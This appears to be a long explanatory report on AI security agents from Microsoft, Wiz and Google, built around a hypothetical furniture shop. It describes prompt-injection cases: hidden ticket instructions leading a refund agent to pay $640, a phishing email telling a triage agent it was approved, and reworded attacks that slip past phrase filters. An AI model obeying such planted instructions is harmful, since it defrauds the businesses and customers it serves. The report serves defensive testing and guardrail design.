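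*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* describes the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, a related Defender agent that Freitas and Gharib (2026) built to look for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. It leaves triage to other systems. To find the few relevant events among thousands of log entries, a language model chooses which logs to search and how far back to go. The agent retrieves entries that mention the users, devices and addresses in the incident, condenses the repetitive ones, picks out any new accounts or machines worth following, and searches once more. One round often missed what the attacker did next, and more than two brought in too much noise. In a typical incident, the process reduced about 3,500 entries to about 900.

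The agent then proposes explanations for what it found, including innocent ones such as routine administration, and looks for entries that support or contradict each. It leaves existing alerts out of this evidence so that it doesn't conclude an account was taken over merely because another alert named it.

A typical investigation took 28 minutes, about a third as long as the 85-minute phishing campaign that Microsoft uses to argue for automation. On average, retrieving and organising the logs took 89% of the investigation time. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported at the July launch that Perception's shared security data is meant to keep its agents from repeatedly gathering the same raw signals.

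The Wiz Blue Agent does a similar job for cloud systems, using two sub-agents. Suppose the shop's web server starts copying its order database to an unfamiliar storage account. The forensics sub-agent examines scripts and programs that a Wiz sensor collected from the server when the alert fired. The code-analysis sub-agent checks whether a developer recently changed the application to do this. If it finds an approved change that adds a nightly backup, the copying is probably legitimate. Wiz says analysts can see the agent's questions, the data it retrieved and how each piece affected the verdict. Customers can set up workflows that escalate an incident or start containment based on the verdict and the agent's confidence in it.

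### Writing a new detection rule

After the theft, the shop would want an earlier warning of any similar attack. Microsoft's Detection Authoring Agent turns reports of attacks into detection rules, which are saved searches that raise an alert when they find a match. A detection rule for this case might check whether someone signs in from a new address and, within half an hour, creates a mailbox rule that hides messages about payments.

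According to *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the November release, the agent's proposed rules first run against the organisation's past data, and an analyst then decides whether to use them. The trial run is a good way to estimate false alarms. If a rule would have fired 60 times last month and all 60 alerts came from employees on holiday, it needs more work. The trial run is much less useful for finding missed attacks, because the shop's history may contain only one attack. For example, a rule with a half-hour limit would miss a thief who waits 40 minutes before hiding the invoices.

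Microsoft researchers have tested how well agents write such rules, though not the Detection Authoring Agent itself. For *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), they staged attacks on Linux machines and Microsoft's cloud and recorded the logs. Each agent received the logs and published threat reports, and had to produce a working rule. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. Intermediate steps, such as finding the right report and logs, counted for 35% of the score, and the finished rule for 65%. Claude earned about 76% of the available credit for the steps but only 57% for the rule. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may do better, but the results support having an analyst check each rule before it goes live.

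### The 80% claim

In November, Microsoft announced that the Triage Agent could triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Antipov reports that Microsoft based the estimate on about 8 million signals and doesn't guarantee the same result for every customer.

Microsoft's 80% figure measures coverage, the share of alerts on which the agent can reach a verdict. Microsoft gave no figure alongside it for accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. An agent could reach the same coverage by closing alerts without reading them.

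The 80.1% that Freitas and Gharib report for the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent measures precision, the share of an agent's alerts that are real, which is different from what the previous figure measures. Customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and accepted 871. The grades came from 208 of the tens of thousands of organisations that had the agent, and customers may grade alerts that are unusually good or bad. To estimate what the agent misses, Microsoft's experts took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of each attack, and checked whether the agent could recover the hidden activity. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it recovered about two-thirds, and 97% of the alerts it raised were correct. Ten incidents is a small sample, but Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) noted in May that virtually no rival had published comparable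 figures from live use.

The Triage Agent's best-known result comes from an experiment on its earlier, email-only version. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono randomly assigned analysts to sort reported emails with or without the agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% longer on malicious emails, which suggests they weren't simply accepting the agent's verdicts.

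A randomised trial is strong evidence that a good triage agent helps people, but it can't show how often this agent makes mistakes, because the agent classified every email in the test set correctly. About 12% of the emails were malicious, so a perfect agent that removed the harmless ones would increase the share of real attacks in the queue more than eightfold, which alone could account for most of the gain. Bono also modelled a case in which the agent's precision and detection rate were both 80%, which is closer to what a buyer should worry about. Microsoft (2026) later described the result as the agent identifying 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone, but the trial measured how much analysts found per minute with the agent's help.

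### What accuracy means when most alerts are false

In a hypothetical month, the shop's systems produce 10,000 alerts. The agent handles 8,000 of them, matching Microsoft's 80%, and 40 of those 8,000 are real attacks. In this example, the agent recognises 95% of real attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly closes 98% of false alarms (its specificity).

| | Agent escalates | Agent closes | Total |
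|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 159 | about 7,801 | 7,960 |
| Total | about 197 | about 7,803 | 8,000 |

Analysts now receive about 197 alerts instead of 8,000, plus the 2,000 the agent couldn't handle. This greatly reduces their work, even though only 19% of the escalated alerts are real. However, the agent also closed two real attacks, and analysts may never look at them again.

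The agent judges 98% of alerts correctly. An agent that closed every alert would be right 99.5% of the time but miss all 40 attacks, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's single accuracy figure. The share of real attacks in the queue matters as much as the agent's skill. If 55% of the 8,000 alerts were real, as the lower industry estimates of false alarms imply, the same agent would close 220 real attacks.

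An independent test suggests that 95% sensitivity is hard to reach. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts recorded during a four-day attack, 225 of them connected to it. The agents had to decide what to search for in the surrounding logs before closing or escalating each alert. The test compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The best design, which was also the cheapest, made at most three searches before deciding.

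The agents' logs show why they failed. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. The agents treated an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they may only have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 correct ones.

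Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these tasks. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second agent uses the evidence to challenge that verdict, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A judge then decides between them or asks for more evidence. To close an alert, the judge needs either a reasonably complete search or positive evidence that the activity was harmless. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and cost about 11 cents per alert. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they could show that the judge helped, but not that the challenger did.

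These results are encouraging, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, an early stage of an attack. The system missed all three alerts about another kind of scan. It also missed one of the two alerts about an attacker gaining greater privileges, the kind a company would least want to miss. These samples are too small to estimate how often the system would miss either kind.

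Real attacks also made up 18% of the test's alerts, far more than in the shop's queue. In the test, 95% of the alerts the system escalated were real attacks. With the same error rates on the shop's 8,000 alerts, it would catch about 39 attacks and raise about 94 false alarms, so only about 29% of its escalations would be real. To learn how many false alarms to expect, a buyer has to test the agent on the buyer's own alerts.

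### Relying on the Blue Agent

Some customers already let an agent close alerts before staff check them. Atman Trivedi, director of information security at the consulting firm ZS Associates, says on Wiz's website that the company is "fully relying on the Blue Agent for some of the low severity alerts". Staff review the closed alerts together at the end of each shift.

This is a sensible place to start, but an alert gets its severity before anyone investigates it, and a serious attack may at first produce only minor alerts. The delay can also matter, since an attacker could have most of a shift to work before a person sees the mistake. In the invented case, the agent closed 7,803 alerts, of which only two were real. A random sample of 100 would have less than a 3% chance of including either. Checking all the closed alerts quickly might do better, but people who have agreed with an agent thousands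 of times may not read the next explanation carefully.

As another precaution, the research company Owkin ran manual investigations alongside the agents. Jacob Barnes, its head of cloud security, reports that the two reached the same conclusions "10 out of 10 times." That may be a figure of speech, but even ten matches in ten alerts would be weak evidence. If one alert in 200 is real, as in the shop's queue, ten randomly chosen alerts have a 95% chance of containing no real attack, so an agent that closed every alert would probably have agreed with the analysts too. A better trial would mix known attacks, from past incidents or a red-team exercise, into the agent's queue and count how many it closed.

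### Morgan Stanley's 90 seconds

Google's most prominent customer figure comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, deSouza (2026), writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the bank cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from "a reactive 45-minute window to proactive mitigation in 90 seconds or less".

The numbers don't match. A fall from 45 minutes (2,700 seconds) to 90 seconds is a cut of 96.7%. A cut of 99.9% would bring the time down to 2.7 seconds, which is consistent with "or less", but it would be odd to advertise 2.7 seconds as 90. A time of 90 seconds would be a 99.9% cut only if the bank had started at 25 hours.

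The figures may measure different things. DeSouza uses the percentage for detection and the 90 seconds for mitigation, but elsewhere in the same article describes the 90 seconds as a "90-second resolution". Detection ends when the bank learns of a threat, mitigation when it limits the damage, and resolution when it has dealt with the problem. In the shop's case, detection came at 9:03, blocking the account might have taken until 9:20, and the last customer might not have called back until the afternoon. The 99.9% could have come from a separate measurement of detection at Morgan Stanley, but deSouza doesn't give the start and end times for that measurement.

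Even 96.7% would be a large improvement. But deSouza credits it to a programme of Google and Wiz products, so the figure doesn't isolate the Blue Agent's contribution. Speed also has to be judged alongside accuracy, because finishing an investigation in 90 seconds doesn't help if the agent dismisses a real attack.

### Guardrails on inputs, outputs and tool calls

A company also has to defend its own AI agents while they work. Blue agents mostly investigate what has already happened, while a guardrail checks what an agent reads or is about to do and can stop it. The shop's refund agent, which pays out $640 after reading hidden instructions in a ticket, could have guardrails in three places.

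An input guardrail would check each ticket before the agent reads it and hold any that seems to contain instructions for a machine. An output guardrail would check the agent's reply, for example to stop it from sending one customer another's address. A tool-call guardrail would compare the requested refund with the ticket. Because the complaint is about a plant pot and the refund is for a table, the guardrail would hold the payment for a person to check. That comparison would be the same even if the input guardrail missed the hidden text and the agent wrote a polite reply about the pot.

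If the refund tool's permissions prevent it from paying more than $50 without a manager's approval, that limit holds whatever the ticket says. Many guardrails, by contrast, have to judge whether a text is hostile, and that judgement can be wrong. A guardrail that is itself a language model may even obey the text it is supposed to inspect. But a permission that lets the agent refund broken tables also allows the fraudulent refund. It therefore makes sense to limit permissions first and use guardrails for the harmful actions that remain possible.

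Some companies also watch their agents for unusual behaviour. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* recommends that each organisation write its own rules, because ready-made ones can't capture what is normal for its agents. If the shop's agent usually issues a dozen refunds a day, a rule could raise an alert at 40. These rules run in the background, so they don't slow the agent down, but they also don't stop the first bad refund.

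### Testing a guardrail

Testers have to measure the attacks a guardrail misses, the legitimate work it blocks and the delay it adds. They run the same hostile and ordinary tickets through the agent twice, first with the guardrail on and then with it off. Without the second run, they may credit the guardrail with stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

The ordinary tickets should include some that look suspicious. For example, a customer might paste in a scam email that claims to come from the shop and ask whether it is genuine. A filter that blocks this ticket stops a customer who was trying to help. Small error rates also add up over repeated checks. Suppose a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless texts and checks five tool results per ticket. If its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 4.9% of legitimate tickets.

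Delay accumulates in the same way. A check that takes 0.3 seconds, run before and after each of the five calls, adds three seconds, which a caller would notice on the telephone but not in an email reply. The slowest checks matter as well as the average, because some guardrails let an action through if the check takes too long. The tester needs to know whether the guardrail does this, and count any harmful actions that get through this way as missed attacks.

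A buyer needs more than one of these measurements. For example, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack in the AutoDojo tests, but it let some new attacks through and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by over a third. Extra safeguards also helped only partly in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

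The tester also has to remove cases in which the attack itself makes the user's task impossible, as some attacks in AgentDojo do. Otherwise a guardrail will seem to have blocked work that no agent could have done. When the shop changes a guardrail in response to a test, it should rerun the ordinary tickets as well as the attacks.

### Guardrails for the blue agents themselves

Blue agents need the same protection, because attackers write much of what these agents read. An attacker could hide a line in a phishing email to tell the Triage Agent that the security team has already approved the message.

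Microsoft lists fairly narrow permissions for the Triage Agent. It can read the relevant evidence and manage alerts, but the list doesn't include isolating a computer or deleting an account. However, the agent must be able to close alerts, so an attacker only needs to get it to close the right one. Microsoft also restricts what the agent can learn. An analyst's correction affects future verdicts only if an authorised user chooses to teach it to the agent, which makes it harder for a hostile email to plant a false rule in the agent's memory.

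Freitas and Gharib's agent has guardrails on its inputs and outputs. It receives data in fixed structures, uses Microsoft's filters for prompt injection, and must answer in a set format with evidence for its claims. If its answers keep failing the checks, the system discards them. These guardrails stop an attacker from making the agent send arbitrary text to analysts, but a wrong verdict in the right format can still pass. And because the agent's job is to raise alerts, an attacker who could make its answers fail repeatedly might prevent an alert. The paper reports no success rate for attackers who shape their activity to confuse the agent, and leaves them for future research.

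In August, United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) asked for evidence of how Perception's controls behave when an agent is wrong, manipulated or working from bad information. To test a triage agent, a company could take 200 real phishing emails that the agent correctly escalates, add hidden instructions to a copy of each, and submit the copies. If the agent closes a copy, that attack succeeded only because of the added text.

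## How green agents turn a finding into a fix

A green agent works out what to change in response to a finding. Suppose a red agent discovers that the furniture shop's order-tracking page shows a customer's name, address and purchases to anyone who enters an order number. The numbers run in sequence, so a stranger could collect the whole customer list by entering them one after another. The finding includes proof of the leak, but the shop still has to find out what caused it, who should fix it and which fix would do the least harm.

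### From the finding to its cause

The agent first looks for the root cause. Wiz describes its Green Agent as tracing a problem through cloud resources, access policies, network paths and code changes. At the shop, the agent would start with the tracking page's address, identify the machine that serves the page, and search the code on that machine until it found a function that looks up orders without checking who is asking. The returns page uses the same function, so correcting the function would close the leak on both pages, while repairing only the tracking page would leave it open on the returns page.

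The agent then recommends that the customer fix or ignore the issue, gives a confidence score, and may suggest a different severity. Ignoring the issue is right when the data is meant to be public. But Wiz says the agent also considers whether the customer has ignored similar issues for the same reason. If the shop's staff once dismissed a leak because they misunderstood it, the agent could repeat their mistake, so someone also needs to review the ignored findings periodically.

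Next, the agent identifies an owner for the finding. Security staff often can't change an application's code, and a finding can sit for weeks while teams argue about whose it is. Wiz's agent suggests an owner, and the security team can assign the issue with one click. The last person to edit the file may be a contractor who has since left, so the agent also needs reliable records of who is responsible for what.

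The shop could stop the leak within minutes by changing a setting to take the page offline, but customers could then no longer track their orders. It could also narrow the page's database permissions so that the page can read delivery dates but not addresses, which would limit what a stranger learns. To remove the cause, the shop has to change the code so that it checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

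A sensible plan might be to take the page offline for an afternoon while a developer corrects the function. Wiz's agent follows the same principle of containing a risk before fixing it. It may also recommend correcting the source code before rebuilding a container, the packaged copy of an application that runs on a server. If somebody fixed only the running copy, the next release, built from the old source, would bring back the leak.

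A repair can also make a service unavailable, so Wiz's agent marks any step that could do this as suggested or optional and explains how to undo it. The agent then writes the commands, new cloud settings or code for the repair. It can put a code change into a pull request so other developers can review it before it joins the main code.

Wiz customers can let some repairs run automatically. In Wiz's examples, a high-confidence verdict triggers the repair, such as blocking public access to a storage folder or patching a vulnerable machine, while a lower-confidence verdict goes to a developer for approval. If blocking a folder made the shop's product photographs disappear from its website, the shop could restore access in seconds, but a bad patch may be much harder to reverse. Confidence in the verdict is therefore not enough to decide which repairs to automate. Wiz's launch posts also don't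 include figures for how often high-confidence verdicts are right.

### How CodeMender writes and tests a patch

In Google AI Threat Defense, the Green Agent can pass the coding to CodeMender, an agent that came from Google DeepMind research. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), CodeMender scans the code for flaws, then writes an exploit for each suspected flaw and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer manages. If the exploit works, CodeMender writes a patch. A language model judges whether the patch would disrupt anything the application already does, and a developer reviews the change before it enters the repository.

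*Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (DeSouza, 2026) adds that the platform generates tests for every fix and records which model wrote each patch and when. If a model turned out to make the same mistake repeatedly, the company could use this record to find and recheck all of that model's patches.

Generated tests can rest on the same mistaken assumption as the patch. Suppose CodeMender patches the tracking page on the assumption that customers only need to see their latest order, then tests the patch with an invented customer who has placed one order. The test passes and strangers can no longer read other people's orders, but a customer who ordered a table in May and a chair in June can't track the table. A language-model judge might also miss this unless somebody had told it how the shop works.

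The exploit is a better check on security because it existed before the patch, and it either still retrieves a stranger's address or doesn't. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel explain how CodeMender uses the exploit to confirm a flaw, but they don't say whether it reruns the exploit on the patched code. Rerunning it would take little effort, and a buyer should ask whether CodeMender does so.

Google has since added controls on the agent. According to *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026), customers can run the exploits in a separate virtual machine, and CodeMender now has human checks on writing local files and executing commands. Customers can also save money by scanning only the files that have changed since the last scan.

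Pogorelec quotes Ivan Fontarensky, a chief technology officer at the defence company Thales, saying that an early evaluation of CodeMender showed "the potential to reduce vulnerability discovery time by over 95%". Thales kept validation and repair under human oversight, so the evaluation is not evidence that CodeMender's patches can be applied without human review.

### How often automatic patches are right

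Some of the best public evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

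The totals combine seven systems, so a customer with only one of them would probably have had fewer patches. The cost is an average over all tasks, including unsuccessful ones, so each working patch cost more than $152. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, though, and current systems would probably do better.

Many of the competition's flaws were also easier to check than the shop's leak. If an input crashes a program before the patch but not afterwards, the patch has had some effect. The order-tracking page ran as written and never crashed, so only somebody who knows that addresses are private can tell that its output was wrong.

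Even for flaws with a clear test, a patch can pass and still be wrong. Automatic repair systems usually accept a patch if the exploit stops working and the program still passes its old tests. When human developers repair a flaw, they often also write new tests that capture how the program should behave. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* collected 209 past flaws with such tests and ran them on patches from three automatic systems. More than 40% of the patches that had passed the usual checks failed the developers' tests.

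Some of that 40% of patches may have been safe. A developer's test may require a particular error message, for example, when a different one would be just as safe. But some patches hide a symptom without removing its cause. If a program crashes on long file names, a patch might reject only the exact file that the exploit used, which leaves the flaw in place, or every file name over 50 characters, which turns away legitimate files. Either patch would stop the exploit and still pass old tests that contain only short names.

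### Microsoft's patches and shields

Security vendors use "patching" to mean both writing a fix and installing one. CodeMender writes new code for software that the customer can change. Companies also have to install updates written by others, such as Microsoft's monthly fixes for Windows. The hard part there is deciding which update to install first and installing it on thousands of computers without interrupting anyone's work.

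Microsoft's early publicity for Project Perception suggested that its agents could "write and deploy software patches", as Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reported in July. Forrester described the aim as closing security gaps with as little human involvement as possible. United Nations University saw value in safely shortening the time between finding a problem and fixing it, but wrote that the idea also deserves serious scrutiny.

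The green agents that Microsoft described in November are mainly for installing existing updates. According to Microsoft (2026), the Posture Prioritization Agent scores each exposure on factors such as how likely an attack is, whether an attacker can reach the weakness, and how important the affected machine is. It also looks for single fixes that would help several machines. If 40 of the shop's laptops have the same outdated PDF reader, one update might do more good than five separate repairs to less important machines.

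The Risk Reduction Agent then turns the ranking into a plan. When an update is available, it coordinates the installation through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's devices, but the IT staff control the deployment. Many companies already divide the work this way, between a security team that knows which weaknesses matter and an IT team that can change the computers. Microsoft says the two often communicate through tickets and manual handoffs. An agent that passes the reasons for a repair from one team to the other could save time even if it never installed anything.

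Sometimes a company can't install an update straight away. For example, fixing a serious flaw in the shop's database server might require a restart on the busiest Saturday of the year. The Risk Reduction Agent can recommend a shield, a temporary restriction that makes the flaw harder to reach. The shield might allow only the shop's own web server to connect to the database. Shields can also restrict other access paths or tighten permissions, and they expire once the update is in place.

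Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) reports that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates remain unpatched for more than five days, which leaves a gap for shields to cover. But in the preview, the agent offers shields only for flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server remotely. Microsoft says these make up 37% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, so almost two-thirds are not covered.

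A preventive shield needs the customer's approval, and the customer can remove it with one click. During an attack, Microsoft Defender's attack-disruption feature applies shields without waiting for approval. This exception is reasonable because a shield is reversible and a delay would help the attacker. But a shield leaves the flaw in place. An intruder who has already taken over the shop's web server could still reach the database through the one connection that the shield allows.

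### What customers can get

The product names suggest that finished repair agents are on sale, but most of them are still in preview.

| Product or feature | What it does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz Green Agent | Finds the cause and owner, and drafts the fix | Public preview, August 2026 |
| Google CodeMender | Proves flaws in code and writes patches | Preview, 5 November 2026 |
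| Microsoft Posture Prioritization Agent | Ranks exposures | Generally available, 17 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Risk Reduction Agent | Plans updates and shields, and coordinates installation | Public preview, 17 November 2026 |
| Microsoft vulnerability shielding | Restricts access to a flaw until an update is in place | Preview, 17 November 2026 |

The only one of these agents that is generally available decides what to repair but leaves the repair to someone else. This helps explain why Microsoft promises green agents that "remediate and harden" on its product page but also describes them there as recommending actions. The released agent fits the description of recommending actions, while the Risk Reduction Agent comes closer to remediating and hardening.

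Although the agents are in preview, Wiz names the financial-technology company Fireblocks, the AI company Rogo and the logistics company project44 as Green Agent customers in Bedi's *The ROI of Agentic Remediation*. A preview product may change at short notice, and a company should be cautious about letting one alter its live systems without a person's approval.

### Repairing a target agent

The shop's refund agent, which paid out $640 because of a hostile ticket, needs a different kind of repair. The shop rents the language model and can't patch it, so it has to change the system around it.

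| Change | Example at the shop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tool permissions | The refund tool pays only if the warehouse has recorded a return | Customers with damaged goods need another route |
| Approval for risky actions | An employee approves refunds above $100 | The employee may trust a misleading summary |
| Changed instructions | The agent's instructions say that tickets can't change the refund policy | The model may obey the ticket anyway |
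| New guardrail rule | A filter holds refunds for orders that the visible complaint doesn't mention | A thief can complain openly about the table |

Changing the tool's permissions is the strongest of these repairs, because nothing written in a ticket can get around a check of the warehouse's records. Claims for damaged goods rest on a photograph that somebody still has to judge, so the shop could send those claims to an employee.

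New instructions are the easiest change to make and often the first one a developer tries. They may well reduce the attack's success rate. But they reach the model as text, just as the attack does, so the shop is relying on the model to give the shop's text more weight than the thief's. It makes more sense to use them alongside a limit on the tool than in place of one.

Testing platforms differ in how much of the repair they offer to do. Prisma AIRS links each finding to a guardrail setting that the shop can change. Lasso and Aona advertise automatic repair, so the shop would not have to change the setting itself.

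A platform can automatically change only what it controls. It can add a rule to its own guardrails, but it can't make the refund tool check the warehouse's records unless the shop gives it access to the tool's code. An automatic repair may therefore add a filter when a stricter tool would be better for the shop. Before turning on automatic repairs, a buyer should find out what they change, whether staff can undo them, and whether the platform checks that honest customers can still get refunds.

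### Why a retest needs new attacks

Replaying the original ticket after a repair tests only that ticket. Suppose the ticket claimed that "finance has approved" the refund, and the shop adds a filter for that phrase. The original ticket now fails every time, so a report could mark the finding as fixed. The thief then writes that "accounts signed this off", or makes the same claim in Portuguese, and receives $640. The filter blocks one wording of the attack, but the agent still follows instructions in tickets, and the refund tool still carries them out.

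A better method is to keep some attacks away from whoever designs the repair. If an attacker model has found 40 tickets that work, the shop could give the developer 20 and hold back the rest. If a new rule stops all 20 tickets the developer saw but only 11 of the others, it mostly recognises particular wording. An automatic repair system needs the same separation, because a model that reads every successful attack can easily write a filter that blocks those attacks and little else.

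The attacker model should then attack the repaired agent from scratch. The 40 old tickets were written before the repair, so none was designed to get around the new rule. An attacker model that can see its tickets being held might stop hiding its instructions and complain openly that the table arrived cracked. The guardrail that compares the complaint with the refund would let this through, because both concern the table. The warehouse check would still block the payment, a difference between the two repairs that testing a single old ticket would not have shown.

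Ordinary software also needs testing with new variants of the original request. For the order-tracking page, a tester should repeat that request and also try the returns page, the mobile app and a different customer's login. These tests need fewer repetitions than tests of an agent. The tester should also check that customers can still see all their own orders, which would expose the patch that showed only the latest one.

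If the repaired agent still requests the $640 refund in 30 of 100 tickets and the tool blocks it each time, that may be a good result for refunds. The agent's behavior becomes a problem if the shop later gives it a tool for issuing gift cards and forgets to set a limit.

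## How the agents are coordinated and what people must approve

Dealing with the leak on the furniture shop's order-tracking page takes several agents: one to prove that the page shows strangers other people's orders, one to check whether a thief has already exploited the leak, and one to propose a change. The platform also needs rules for when each agent works, what it may touch and when a person must give approval. Microsoft Perception comes with ready-made workflows, while Wiz gives customers a tool for building their own.

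### One finding through Perception's six layers

Microsoft divided Perception into six layers when it announced the product in July. The shop's leak would involve all of them:

| Layer | What it supplies | Its part in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and sensors | Records from computers, accounts, cloud services and applications | The web server's log lists who requested which orders |
| Context | A continuously updated map of the company's assets, identities and risks | The map links the tracking page to the customer database |
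| Models | Language models, chosen to suit each task | A cheap model sorts the site's pages, and a stronger one works out how to reach a stranger's order |
| Harness | Coordination of the models and agents | It starts the red agent, passes on the proof and waits for approval |
| Agents | Red, blue and green specialists | Red proves the leak, blue searches the log for thieves, and green proposes a firewall rule |
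| Actuators | Connections to products that can change something | The firewall applies the rule |

Microsoft collects more than 165 trillion signals a day from its own products and over 500 outside connectors, according to Spcnet.it. No model could read them all, so Perception uses a context layer to condense them into the shared map that its agents consult.

The three agents share a map, so its errors and gaps affect all of them. In *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Montenegro (2026) points out that real intrusions tend to start in the places such maps miss, including forgotten systems, unmanaged accounts and out-of-date inventories. If a developer at the shop once put a test copy of the tracking page on an unregistered server, the red agent may never attack it and the blue agent may never look at its logs.

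Microsoft says Perception picks a model for each task by weighing quality, reliability, latency and cost. Forrester recommends this approach for any such product. With this approach, the model behind an agent can change, so a customer who tested the agent in September may be using a different model in November.

The harness assigns work to the agents. At the July launch, according to Montenegro, it used an orchestrator, which is an agent that decides which other agent should take the next task, and a message bus, which carries information between them. The orchestrator's mistakes are easy to overlook. If it wrongly decides that the leak needs no investigation, the blue agent never receives the case and so makes no error.

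Much of the work follows playbooks, predefined sequences of agent tasks aimed at one security outcome. Staff can select a playbook or describe what they want in a chat. Microsoft said in November that triggers can also start the triage and investigation playbooks before an analyst opens the alert.

*Benchmarking Microsoft Perception for Agentic Pen Testing* (Microsoft, 2026) describes two playbooks that the shop's leak would need. "Run web pen test" attacks web applications that the customer has authorised it to test. "Protect web app" uses the results to recommend changes, such as new firewall rules in Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that sits between a website and its visitors. Perception applies the rules once a person approves them.

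A firewall rule might block any visitor who requests dozens of order numbers in a minute. That would slow a thief down, but the page would still not check who is asking, so a patient thief could collect a few addresses an hour. The playbook could therefore finish successfully even though a developer still needs to correct the code.

Perception records each piece of work in a session. According to United Nations University, a session includes what the agents did and recommended, what people approved and where they intervened. For the shop, the session would link the red agent's proof to the firewall rule and the employee who approved it.

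### What Microsoft still holds back

In July, Microsoft left autonomous remediation out of the preview. Montenegro reported that reversible actions, such as isolating a computer, would come later in the year, and that riskier ones, such as patching a machine, would still need human approval. In its November announcement, Microsoft still described the Attack Investigation Agent as recommending that a customer isolate a device.

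Other limits have been only partly lifted. At launch, the agents worked only within Microsoft Defender. Three of the blue agents can now use data from certain other vendors, but Kovacs lists integrations among the features still in preview. The agents that test web applications and those that plan repairs are also in preview, and the shop would need both.

Microsoft explains on its product page how to choose a playbook or state an objective, but doesn't mention editing a playbook's steps. A company with its own rules should check before buying whether it can do this. The shop, for example, might want to add a step requiring its web developer as well as its security team to agree to any firewall change.

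### Paying by use

Perception's bill depends on how much work its agents do. When alerts start investigations automatically, the amount of work depends partly on attackers and badly written detection rules. A phishing campaign that reaches 3,000 employees could cost far more to investigate than an ordinary day's alerts.

Microsoft gives administrators a cost estimator and a dashboard that shows spending by agent, playbook and user. Customers can also set a budget, but Microsoft doesn't explain on the product page what happens when the budget runs out. If the agents keep running, the budget doesn't limit spending. If they stop, an attacker could use up the budget with harmless alerts before starting the real attack.

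Customers who commit for one or three years buy an AI Flex Plan, which also covers products such as GitHub Copilot. The shop could move unused money from one product to another, but a month with many security problems could also use up the money set aside for its developers.

Microsoft claims that one Perception workflow does roughly 146 hours of specialist work, according to Montenegro. That is more than three and a half working weeks, and would justify a large bill at a company that already pays people to do that work. A small shop that has never had its website tested wouldn't save money, though the extra security may be worth buying.

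### Wiz Workflows

Wiz Workflows is a drag-and-drop tool in which customers set when agents act and when a person decides. They can make the next step depend on an agent's confidence, as when repairs run automatically after a high-confidence verdict.

Forrester says the main difference between the two products is that Wiz lets users coordinate its agents, whereas Microsoft builds the coordination into the system. The contrast isn't absolute, because Perception has fixed playbooks and its customers also set approval rules. Still, a sequence the customer has drawn is easier to predict and audit than one an orchestrator chooses, though it covers only situations the customer thought of.

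One of Wiz's example workflows handles suspicious logins. It takes the Blue Agent's analysis, asks the user on the chat service Slack whether the login was theirs, and alerts the security team if they don't recognise it. This would settle many false alarms in seconds. But if the thief who took over the shop bookkeeper's account can also open the bookkeeper's Slack, the thief can answer yes. A safer workflow would send the question to a phone number the shop already has and treat the answer as only one piece of evidence.

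### The chatbot demonstration

Wiz's launch example of the exposed chatbot shows how its agents are meant to work together. Once the Red Agent has proved the authentication bypass, the Green Agent searches records of past repairs for an efficient fix. A workflow can then restrict public access to a machine automatically, or send the recommendation to a person and open a ticket for the developer.

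Meanwhile, the Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity in the container that runs the chatbot. It has to determine whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, because fixing the flaw won't reveal this. If someone has already taken customers' financial data, the company may have to notify those customers even after it closes the bypass.

Wiz doesn't explain whose activity the Blue Agent detected. It might have been the Red Agent's, since a red agent extracting data from a chatbot looks much like a real attacker doing the same. Because the platform runs the tests, it could label their traffic so that the blue agents don't waste time investigating it. The label should match only the test's exact requests and source. With a broader label, such as "ignore everything unusual on this machine during the test", a real attacker could go unnoticed.

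Running the agents in parallel can also destroy evidence. The Green Agent might recommend rebuilding the container, which would be a sound repair but could erase files that the Blue Agent needs for its investigation. A careful workflow would block outside access, save a copy of the container, let the Blue Agent investigate the copy, and only then rebuild. Because blocking access cuts customers off from the chatbot, the company may want a person to approve that step.

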